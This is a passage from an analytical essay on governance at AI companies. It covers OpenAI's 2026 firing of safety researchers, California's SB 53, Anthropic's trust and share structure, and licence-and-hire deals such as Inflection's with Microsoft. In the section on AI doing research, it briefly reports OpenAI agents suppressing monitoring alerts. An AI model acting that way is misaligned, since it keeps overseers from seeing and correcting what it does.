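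For a few weeks employees spoke unusually freely. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said publicly that the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade was over 10%, and he kept his job. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Within about three weeks OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and a third safety researcher, Mikita Balesni.

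The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, the Journal's sources said OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The Journal's later investigation, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes the background. Balesni and Korbak had campaigned to keep models writing out their reasoning in a form people can read, because investigators use it to find out why a model misbehaved. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the leak. Its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, and asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The investigators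 found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with him on Signal.

Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters, and the three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed the company's secrets from it first. Greenblatt was working on METR's investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for it. Korbak says he was told only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email, but she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access.

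OpenAI's research leaders said that an investigation had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces their statement, in which they also deny that OpenAI has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email in itself.

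OpenAI had good reason to look for whoever revealed a model's design. But it has not said what the three disclosed, and its remark about the email makes Wang's case harder to understand. Outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers broke a serious rule or whether the leak gave OpenAI an excuse to fire them. That uncertainty may be enough to discourage remaining staff from talking to outside experts. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to do so, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that all three warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues.

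The reasons for two earlier dismissals were also disputed. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team in 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that this was for an alleged leak, but he says it was for taking security concerns to the board. Early in 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, OpenAI said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".

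After their dismissal, Korbak, Balesni and Wang asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion with outside researchers. OpenAI said it agreed with all of this. On 29 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. According to their letter, two employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and were told that testing needed to be quick to keep the releases on schedule (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

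### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers of the most powerful models may not punish these employees for reporting a danger or make them sign away the right to report it. The employees may go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

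Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

The October dismissals show how much SB 53 leaves out. Korbak and Balesni probably count as covered employees, and their complaints to managers might qualify. But the law's list of permitted recipients does not include METR, Redwood or newspapers. A fear that future models will become impossible to monitor may also be too general to count as a specific danger. A broader California law protects employees who report violations of the law, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. SB 53 also does not protect employees who go public when internal channels fail, which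 was the fourth demand of the "Right to Warn" letter.

The Act also doesn't cover public criticism of an employer's politics. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a group that had helped draft SB 53, and another critic. OpenAI said it was looking for links to Musk, who was suing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, objected publicly and said he might be risking his whole career. He kept his job. OpenAI disbanded his team a few months later and made him chief futurist, but no evidence links the change to his objection.

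Even an employee whom the law fully protects can only report concerns. Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast this with the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without being punished. They also propose that an outside supervisor hold the names of employees who challenge a decision, so that junior staff can object without suffering for it. SB 53 does not require a company to wait while someone investigates a warning.

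### When objections succeed

| Case | Demand | People involved | Company's response | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | End one drone contract | About 4,000 signatures, 12 resignations | Did not renew it; pledged to avoid weapons work | Pledge gone since 2025 |
| Gebru, 2020 | Explain or drop objections to a paper | Over 2,600 Google signatures | Ended her employment; revised procedures | Managers still control publication |
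| Superalignment, 2024 | More compute and priority for safety | About 14 of 30 safety staff left | Closed the team | Two later teams also closed |
| OpenAI exit terms, 2024 | Criticise without losing shares | A few former employees | Withdrew the terms | Former staff criticise openly |
| Google's classified work, 2026 | Refuse all of it | Over 600 signatures, several resignations | Signed the contract | Agreement in force |
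| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | A slower pace, led by government | 1,386 signatures | Endorsed the idea; admitted evaluators | No joint slowdown |

The demands that succeeded were narrow, and the company could meet them without changing its business. Maven, for example, was a single contract about to expire, and Google only had to decline to renew it. The number of people involved did not predict the result, since a handful of former OpenAI staff got more of what they asked for than 1,386 signatories did.

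Publicity works best against practices that managers would rather not defend. Hardly anyone could justify taking back employees' earned shares to keep them quiet. Google had a public argument for military work, so exposure did less damage.

Scarce skills give researchers less influence than one might expect. Rivals are bidding hard for DeepMind's researchers, but the current and former staff who spoke to Fortune (2026) attributed recent departures to pay, low morale and shares in rival companies. Axios reports that several Google employees have publicly said they resigned over the Pentagon deal. Google's managers can address most of these reasons with money. To use their scarcity, researchers would have to threaten jointly to leave unless one condition was met, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

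Employees' objections also have a better chance when managers partly agree, though managers tend to grant only what they already agreed with. Amodei and Altman endorsed a slower pace and gave evaluators access. Dean and Hassabis had signed a pledge on autonomous weapons, yet Turner could not get either of them to act on his proposal. In Aghion and Tirole's model, engineers have real authority where they know more than their superiors, which is one possible explanation for the difference between technical and commercial disputes. Google's executives understood the Pentagon contract at least as well as the engineers who opposed it.

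### If AI systems do the research

Most of this bargaining power depends on the company needing its researchers, and AI developers increasingly use AI to build AI. Hart's manager could bargain her $100 debt down to $60 because her $120 project was worth nothing without her. She would lose much of that advantage if AI agents could finish the project without her and earn w dollars. She and the investor would then split only the extra 120 − w that she brings, so the investor would get w + (120 − w)/2, or 60 + w/2. Once w reaches $80, two-thirds of what the project earns with her, the investor gets the full $100 and she can no longer bargain the debt down.

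One reply is that people still direct the work. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that nothing reaches the world until a person decides to ship a model, scale it up or let the agents run. If a laboratory came to depend on fifty people who direct agents instead of a thousand who write code, each would be harder to replace, and they could agree on a joint threat more easily. But the company would choose the fifty, probably avoiding the people most likely to refuse, and could pay them largely in shares.

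People who can check the agents may keep their leverage longer than people who build them. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack in November 2026, the attorney general noted that the company had itself reported agents suppressing monitoring alerts (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Managers who know this have reason not to leave the checking to more agents. But they need human checkers only if they or a regulator insist on a check before going ahead. OpenAI was willing to part with Korbak while outside evaluators were still negotiating their access.

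Automation would also leave fewer witnesses. Employees who have lost their bargaining power can still tell a regulator what they have seen. But in a laboratory of fifty people, fewer would be likely to come forward, and an employer looking for the source of a leak would have far fewer people to investigate.

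## 2021–2026: Anthropic's trust, founders and shareholders

Most of the safety researchers who gave up on OpenAI left one at a time, but Anthropic's founders left together in 2020 and started a competitor the next year. Their leader, Dario Amodei, previously OpenAI's vice-president of research, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that they had left over how to build powerful AI cautiously and honestly and not, as people often said, over the deal with Microsoft. He also said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision. In Hirschman's terms, they chose exit because they no longer expected voice to achieve much.

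Anthropic's founders could write their own company's rules, but like OpenAI they needed investors' money for chips. They made Anthropic a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a mission against profit. But shareholders who want a return have little reason to elect directors who might give it up for the mission. OpenAI had put a nonprofit above its company, whereas Anthropic's founders decided that outsiders would eventually elect most of the company's own board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes this as the company's main innovation.

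### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, outsiders who are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company announced the trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, so it was not a response to that crisis. Anthropic describes it as an "attempt to fine-tune our corporate governance". The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which carries no right to profits but elects directors. At first it could elect only a minority of the board, but this was due to rise to a majority. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, an online analysis of the company's 2024 charter, predicted that the trust would elect three directors out of five. By October 2026 it had the right to elect four out of seven.

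In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) names the four trustees serving at the time. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs in October. The fifth seat was empty. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the arrangements just before the company went public.

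NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees can only elect and remove directors, who could then dismiss the chief executive. The trustees therefore do not have to judge test results themselves, but they have to find directors who can, and those directors will get most of their information from the managers they oversee.

Changing the trust is harder than changing most company rules, though the requirements have varied between documents. The 2024 charter required at least 75% of the board to approve an amendment affecting the trust. On a board of seven, that means six directors, including at least three of the trust's four directors. Loops found nothing in the charter of autumn 2026 that let shareholders override the trust without its consent, and presumed that any such power was in the unpublished trust agreement. The trust's designers had written that a supermajority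 of stockholders could amend it. Late in 2025, an override required either 85% of the voting stock or the combined consent of 75% of the founders' shares, half the first series of preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. Investors therefore needed the support of most of the founders' shares to use the second route.

The designers also wrote that the trust agreement could be enforced by the company and by stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* treats this as a possible way to subvert the trust. Whether it is one depends on what the agreement obliges the trustees to do. Letting stockholders or the company sue trustees for taking bribes would protect the mission, but letting them sue for neglect of shareholders might not.

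### Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with money and computing power, have no ordinary votes. In June 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, Google's stake was worth roughly $135 billion, or about 14% of the company, according to Nolan (2026). Two months earlier, Google had committed up to $40 billion more, with $10 billion to be paid immediately and the rest only if Anthropic met certain milestones. Amazon's holding was harder to value because part of it was in notes that would convert into shares on undisclosed terms. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor's preview, puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, part of which also depends on milestones.

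Both companies hold Class N shares, which have the same right to profits as ordinary shares but carry votes only where the law requires. The shares generally convert into voting stock if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic has also put Class N shares worth about 5% of the company into its Public Benefit Fund.

A sponsor without votes can still withhold its next instalment of funding or delivery of chips. The funding matters less because Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its commitments to buy computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion, matter more because they equal about six times that cash and almost twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate.

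Some of these purchases were part of the same deals as the investments. When Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). A supplier with such a contract hardly needs a vote to make Anthropic care about revenue, because the company would probably still owe most of the money if its directors held back a model for a year.

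The suppliers also own the machines, so in Hart's terms they decide whatever the contracts leave open, such as who gets new chips first during a shortage. Google has an additional motive to favour itself because its Gemini models compete with Anthropic's. But Anthropic buys from several suppliers, which limits how badly any one of them can treat it. Amazon and Google would also hurt themselves by treating Anthropic badly, because they own stakes in it. Augment, citing Fortune, says about half of their recent AI profit gains came from raising the value of those stakes in their accounts.

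### The listing and the founders' share

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, at an offer price of $83 a share, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, founders and other insiders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
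| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on these matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote.

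The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* noted that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. Until the listing, holders of common stock elected two directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Investors with voting preferred stock elected a third, Yasmin Razavi. After the listing, the founders could decide all three elections, so the private investors lost the seat they had controlled.

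Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, citing the amended prospectus, explains that each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC. Any four of the seven can therefore direct the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that Benjamin Mann, an early employee often described as a co-founder, is not a member. Public shareholders get a real say only if the founders cannot reach a majority, in which case the Class F votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders favour a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If Class A votes 60 to 40 in favour, the Class F votes also divide 60 to 40, and the proposal passes.

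The founders also own ordinary shares, which will each give them 1.6% of the total vote after the offering, according to a companion article in Financial Express. Voting together, all seven would have about 61%, including the 50.1% from the Class F share. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce their combined Class A votes to little more than 2% but would not affect the 50.1%. The Class F share therefore allows them to give away most of their wealth and keep control of three seats.

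As founders leave Founder LLC, those who remain need fewer votes to direct the share. Six members still need four votes, but five need three, and three need only two. At that point, two people could outvote every other shareholder on general matters. The share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

Class A holders would then elect the three directors, but they could change the board only slowly. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board will divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, an arrangement once popular as a defence against hostile takeovers. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust would still choose a majority of directors. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. No other group would then hold a permanent majority of votes, and the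 trustees would choose their own successors.

### A dispute over a release

Suppose the trustees want Anthropic to hold back a new model, while the founders and nearly all the public shareholders want it released. The founders have money at stake as well as a view of the risks. At the offer price, each kept shares worth about $20 billion, or about $4 billion after giving away 80%.

The trustees cannot order anyone to stop, because their share carries no vote on general matters and no direct power over the chief executive or Anthropic's release procedure. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found the prospectus unclear about who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor he interviewed, had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. Still, the board directs the company's management, so a majority of directors can tell Dario Amodei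 to wait, and can replace him if he refuses.

The trustees therefore need four of the seven votes to block the release. The three directors whom the founders control will presumably vote for it, so the release goes ahead if even one of the trust's four directors joins them.

In that case the trustees can remove the director and elect another. They need nobody else's vote, because the trust holds the only Class T share, and neither the founders' 50.1% nor the public's 49.9% counts in a Class T election. With a willing candidate, they might do this in days, though they would all need to agree enough to act, and at least two of them have large organisations to run. Once the new director joins, the board can stop the release by four votes to three.

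In early October 2026 the trust had filled only three of its four seats, which would have changed the result. Three votes against release and three for it would have been a tie, and the charter at the time let the chief executive break ties, so Amodei could have settled a dispute over his own plan. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the empty seat before the vote.

The founders can replace their own three directors, but they cannot elect a fourth, even with a unanimous shareholder vote. They could ask shareholders to change the charter, but Delaware law requires the board to approve an amendment first, and the trust's directors would refuse. To win, the founders have to override the trust.

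Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to override the trustees. Employees hold Class E stock, which carries votes on only a few matters, but if the founders are united, those votes could decide a dispute between them and the trustees. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave to defeat a board in 2023, whereas Anthropic's could achieve something similar by voting.

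Employees might well support the founders. Many own shares whose value depends on new models, and most will know the founders better than they know the trustees. But staff who feared the model could withhold their votes, and the trust's decision would then stand. Few researchers elsewhere have any formal vote on such a question. The vote concerns only whether the trust keeps its power, however, so employees cannot use their Class E stock to stop a release that the trustees and founders both favour.

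An override vote would probably take weeks to organise, and the trustees could hold the model back in the meantime. But managers can release a finished model in a day, faster than either side could act. If the trustees learned of a planned release only at the last moment, they would be voting on whether to withdraw a model that customers already had. The trustees' formal power therefore depends on directors who hear about new models early and tell them.

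If the trustees won all these votes, the founders could still resign and ask the staff to follow. Amazon and Google have the chips and the money to employ them, as Microsoft did in 2023. The trust would keep the existing models, but few of the people who built them would want to work for its board. The threat of a mass departure defeated OpenAI's directors, and no class of stock can prevent one.

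### Arguments over the design

The founders defend the Class F share by arguing that investors might otherwise press Anthropic to take risks for profit. In its filing, Anthropic describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts the arrangement with the listing of SpaceX, which concentrated power in Musk. At Anthropic, Amodei has to persuade at least three other founders. The seven founders had stayed together for five years, which suggests they can cooperate, but people who agree so easily may not check one another much.

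Defenders of founder control can also cite its commercial record. Lichtenberg reports data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, on technology companies that went public with more than one class of stock. Since 1980, these companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while technology companies with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. This may only mean that the most promising companies can get investors to accept few votes. The data also measure returns, but Anthropic's founders want extra votes partly so that they can sacrifice returns, and they warn investors that their decisions may conflict with the company's financial interests. The Straits Times cites Meta as an example against trusting founders. For years, Meta resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion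 to resolve such concerns.

The trust is supposed to be the remedy if the founders turn out to be wrong. Critics doubt its independence because the founders helped choose the first trustees, and only trustees can choose new ones. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement might preserve the mission or might compromise the trustees' independence, and called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character. Somebody had to choose the first trustees, and investors would have been a worse choice. The founders' influence should fade as later trustees elect their successors, but only if those trustees look beyond people the founders already know and like.

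The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the directors they elect can have one. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder who serves as lead independent director, has stock units worth about $780,000 at the offer price. A charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares. Hastings would not profit personally from the fund, and the sums are small compared with his wealth. OpenAI's 2019 rules were stricter, barring directors with a financial stake from some votes.

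Because the trust elects most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of its rules on board independence. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the board's nominating committee. She cannot choose the trust's four directors against the trustees' wishes, but the trustees have other jobs, and a committee that finds and vets candidates can influence their choices.

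Mowshowitz objects that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees should have expertise, but the four people serving in October 2026 were known for their work in global health, national security, economics and physics. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who was one of the first trustees, left in 2024 and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. One reply is that the trustees choose directors and do not assess models, so they need to be good judges of people. The directors would then need the expertise in AI safety. The board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has experience deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell, but both men would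 have to rely on Anthropic's researchers or outside evaluators to tell them what a model can do.

There is no public record of the trustees opposing Anthropic's managers. They may have agreed with the managers, won concessions in private because everyone knew they could replace directors, or heard too little to object. Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on its governance plans. In the prospectus it argues that the rules should "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and it has provided for the possibility that the Class T stock disappears. The directors would then still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose, but only shareholders could replace them if they did not.

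## 2024–2026: large companies taking over AI teams

Four months after Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's whole staff, it hired nearly everyone at another start-up, Inflection AI, without buying the company. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had started Inflection in 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, who had once offered $1 billion towards DeepMind's independence. Inflection had about 70 employees, a chatbot called Pi and a valuation of $4 billion. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that Suleyman would run a new division, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as its chief scientist.

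An acquihire is the purchase of a firm mainly for its staff. The press calls Microsoft's version a reverse acquihire, because the larger company hires a start-up's staff without buying the start-up. The term "licence-and-hire deal" is clearer, since the larger company also pays for a licence to the start-up's technology.

### How Microsoft took over Inflection's team

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the deal and set out its parts in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024):

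- Job offers: Microsoft made offers to Inflection's employees one by one, and almost all of them accepted.
- A licence: Microsoft paid to use Inflection's intellectual property. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection still owned the technology and could license it to others. Microsoft said it wanted its new employees to be able to use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit.
- A waiver: Inflection and its shareholders gave up, for a payment, any claim against Microsoft over the hiring.
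- Credit: Microsoft enlarged a credit line it had already given Inflection and relaxed the limits on how Inflection could spend it.
- Help with the handover: some of the people who had moved would give Inflection technical support for a time.

Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters that Inflection had been using.

Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* puts the licence at $620 million and the waiver at about $30 million, less than 5% of the total. A rich sponsor can pay to remove obstacles like the non-solicitation clauses that had made it hard for DeepMind's founders to take their team with them. A source told Fast Company Middle East that the deal was probably worth more than $1 billion once the new employees' pay was included.

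Inflection used the licence fee to pay investors. Hu and Varghese, in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*, report that Greylock, Dragoneer and some others would get 1.5 times their investment. According to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, investors received either $1.10 or $1.50 for each dollar and kept their shares. The fee was about half of the $1.3 billion Inflection had raised in 2023, so it could not have paid every investor at those rates by itself.

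Microsoft told the CMA that it had no reason to buy the whole company because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want a second. Avoiding a purchase had other advantages. Hoffman sat on the boards of both companies, and Robison (2024) notes in Fortune that he would have had to recuse himself from a purchase. Buying a company also usually requires its shareholders' approval.

### What became of the public purpose

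Inflection was a public benefit corporation. When Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan released Pi, they explained in *An Inflection point* (2023) that this status legally obliged them to weigh the company's stated purpose, which included "working for the common good". They called the legal form "a modest step in the right direction".

The obligation applied to Inflection. It did not prevent employees from resigning or pass to Microsoft with the licence, so Microsoft got the team and the right to use the technology without taking on Inflection's purpose.

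Inflection itself kept its public benefit purpose but stopped trying to build the kind of system for which that purpose would have mattered most. Sean White, who replaced Suleyman, told Tech Brew in *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) that the company was still a public benefit corporation and that this was part of the reason it had kept Pi going. But he had turned it towards selling to businesses. He called the race to AGI a distraction and said Inflection would not compete with laboratories building systems of 500,000 or a million chips.

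Whether anyone could have voted on this depends on whether it counted as a sale of the company. Delaware law, which Inflection's description of its duties closely follows, requires stockholders to approve a sale of "all or substantially all" of a corporation's assets. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2022) explains that courts consider whether the assets are vital to the business and whether selling them changes the company's existence and purpose. Losing nearly all its staff certainly changed Inflection, but its directors could argue that they had sold nothing, because the company kept its technology and its employees were never its property.

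The shareholders did have some say, because Microsoft wanted them to sign the waiver, giving up possible legal claims in return for money. Nobody signed on behalf of the people the public purpose was meant to help. EquityZen, a marketplace for shares in private companies, reports that start-ups are rewriting their charters to cover such deals. This may give investors more protection in future, but a clause that guarantees them a payout would not protect a company's mission.

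Inflection could have tried to write its purpose into the licence, for instance by requiring certain tests before Microsoft released anything built on its models. Its three founders were best placed to insist on that, but two of them were about to work for Microsoft.

### Character.AI

Google made a similar deal in August 2024 with Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate real and fictional people. One of its founders, Noam Shazeer, had quit Google in 2021 because it would not release a chatbot he had built. Entrepreneur, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that people inside Google thought the main purpose of the $2.7 billion agreement was to get him back.

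| | Inflection and Microsoft | Character.AI and Google |
|---|---|---|
| Reported price | About $650 million, before staff pay | $2.7 billion |
| Who moved | Two of three founders and most of about 70 staff | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff |
| Investors | Got back 1.1 or 1.5 times their money and kept their shares | Sold their shares at about 2.5 times the last valuation |
| The company afterwards | Sold AI services to businesses | Kept its chatbots but stopped building its own models |

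*Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that Character.AI planned to run its chatbots on freely available models such as Meta's Llama. Its general counsel became interim chief executive, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Founders Rejoin Google in Major Licensing Deal Amid AI Antitrust Concerns*. Grapevine's *Character.ai Shifts Focus to Consumer Products Post $2.7bn Google Deal*, a short summary of a Financial Times article, adds that the remaining employees received ownership of the company, which gave them control just as the people who had made it valuable left. A year later, Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau report in *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money*, its executives were discussing a sale, or new funding at a valuation of more than $1 billion. Google's deal had valued the company at $2.5 billion.

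Shazeer wanted a release and Google refused it, the reverse of the usual dispute over deployment. He could not overrule Google from inside, so he left and released a chatbot himself, and Google then paid heavily for his return. Leaving achieved more for him than arguing had, but it would have done much less for a researcher who wanted to stop a release.

### What competition authorities concluded

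Microsoft argued to the CMA that it had hired Inflection's employees on the open market and that this was not a merger. It said that the employees had resigned and accepted offers individually, that no minimum number had to join, and that Inflection still controlled its own products.

The CMA disagreed. British merger law covers the activities of a business, whichever legal entity runs them, so the CMA asked whether Microsoft had obtained more than it could have by hiring people and buying assets separately. It found that Microsoft had, because the team it acquired had established projects and shared know-how and could continue its work at once. The core team and its know-how would have been enough for merger law to apply, even without the licence. The CMA also observed that intellectual property in this field soon loses its value unless capable people keep developing it.

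The CMA nevertheless cleared Microsoft's deal with Inflection in September 2024. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had very few British users and had been unable to sustain growth in their number, and competitors could easily copy its features. Inflection's public purpose had no bearing on the review, which examined competition. Even a decision to block the deal would have come late, since the formal investigation opened in July, four months after Microsoft announced the hiring.

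American law has been slower to treat hiring as a merger. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to report large acquisitions before completing them, but Fridman (2026) writes in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* that enforcement has traditionally focused on tangible assets. She argues that know-how is a start-up's most valuable asset, and that regulators should look at the sum paid, how many people move and how the start-up changes afterwards. Fortune (2025) reported in May that the Justice Department was investigating Google's deal with Character.AI. In Europe, an outgoing antitrust official expected such deals to face scrutiny, according to a Reuters article cited by Hutchinson (2026). Daily Journal's *Tech giants sidestep antitrust scrutiny with 'reverse acquihires' to snag AI talent* (2026) reports that by January 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia had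 all made such deals within 22 months and regulators had done nothing to stop them.

Avoiding regulators may not be the main reason large companies use reverse acquihires. Competition on the Merits' *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?* raises that doubt, and the Inflection case gives it some support, because the CMA reviewed the deal as a merger and found no harm to competition. Speed and not having to take on an unwanted company are enough reason for a buyer to choose such a deal.

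### Yann LeCun and the reorganisation of Meta

Meta combined a deal of this kind with a reorganisation of its own research. In 2025 it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that labels training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to help lead a new superintelligence laboratory, as Windows Central reports. Google, Scale AI's largest customer, and OpenAI ended their contracts with the company because they feared that the deal would let Meta learn their secrets, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

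Yann LeCun lost much of his influence in the reorganisation. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, had joined Meta 12 years earlier to found its research laboratory, FAIR. He directed FAIR for five years and then became the company's chief AI scientist. Before the reorganisation he reported to Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, and afterwards to Wang, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. LeCun confirmed in November that he was leaving.

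LeCun disagreed with Meta's growing spending on large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, because he thinks they will not lead to human-level intelligence. He said Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotized" by generative AI (Fortune, 2025). He also resented being managed, and The Decoder used his comment on taking instructions as a headline, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Landymore, in *Mark Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit*, attributes his departure mostly to worsening relations with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and with Wang.

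LeCun gave those explanations in an interview with the Financial Times. His leaving statement was friendlier, and People Matters' *Meta loses AI ‘godfather’ Yann LeCun as he quits to launch new* firm reports that he thanked Zuckerberg. Meta had committed to language models and could reasonably want someone who believed in them to run that work. It also had reason to be unhappy with its existing team. Its Llama 4 model had disappointed in April 2025, and LeCun conceded that the published test results were misleading. Zuckerberg lost confidence in the people responsible and sidelined the generative AI group, according to The Decoder.

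Meta had owned FAIR since its creation, so it could redirect the work without anyone's vote, signature or waiver. LeCun had real authority over research as long as Meta's managers left it to him. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that a superior will look more closely as the profit at stake rises, and by 2025 Zuckerberg had far more at stake in AI than when he hired LeCun. LeCun's fame didn't protect his position, but it helped him leave. He started Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which planned to partner with Meta without taking investment from it.

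### xAI inside SpaceX

Elon Musk's xAI gave up its public purpose before anyone took it over. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation. According to The Decoder, Nevada law required an outsider to assess the company's effect on society every year and the company to publish a report. xAI ended that status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The outside assessment was a stronger check than Inflection's promise, but xAI could end it by giving up its benefit corporation status.

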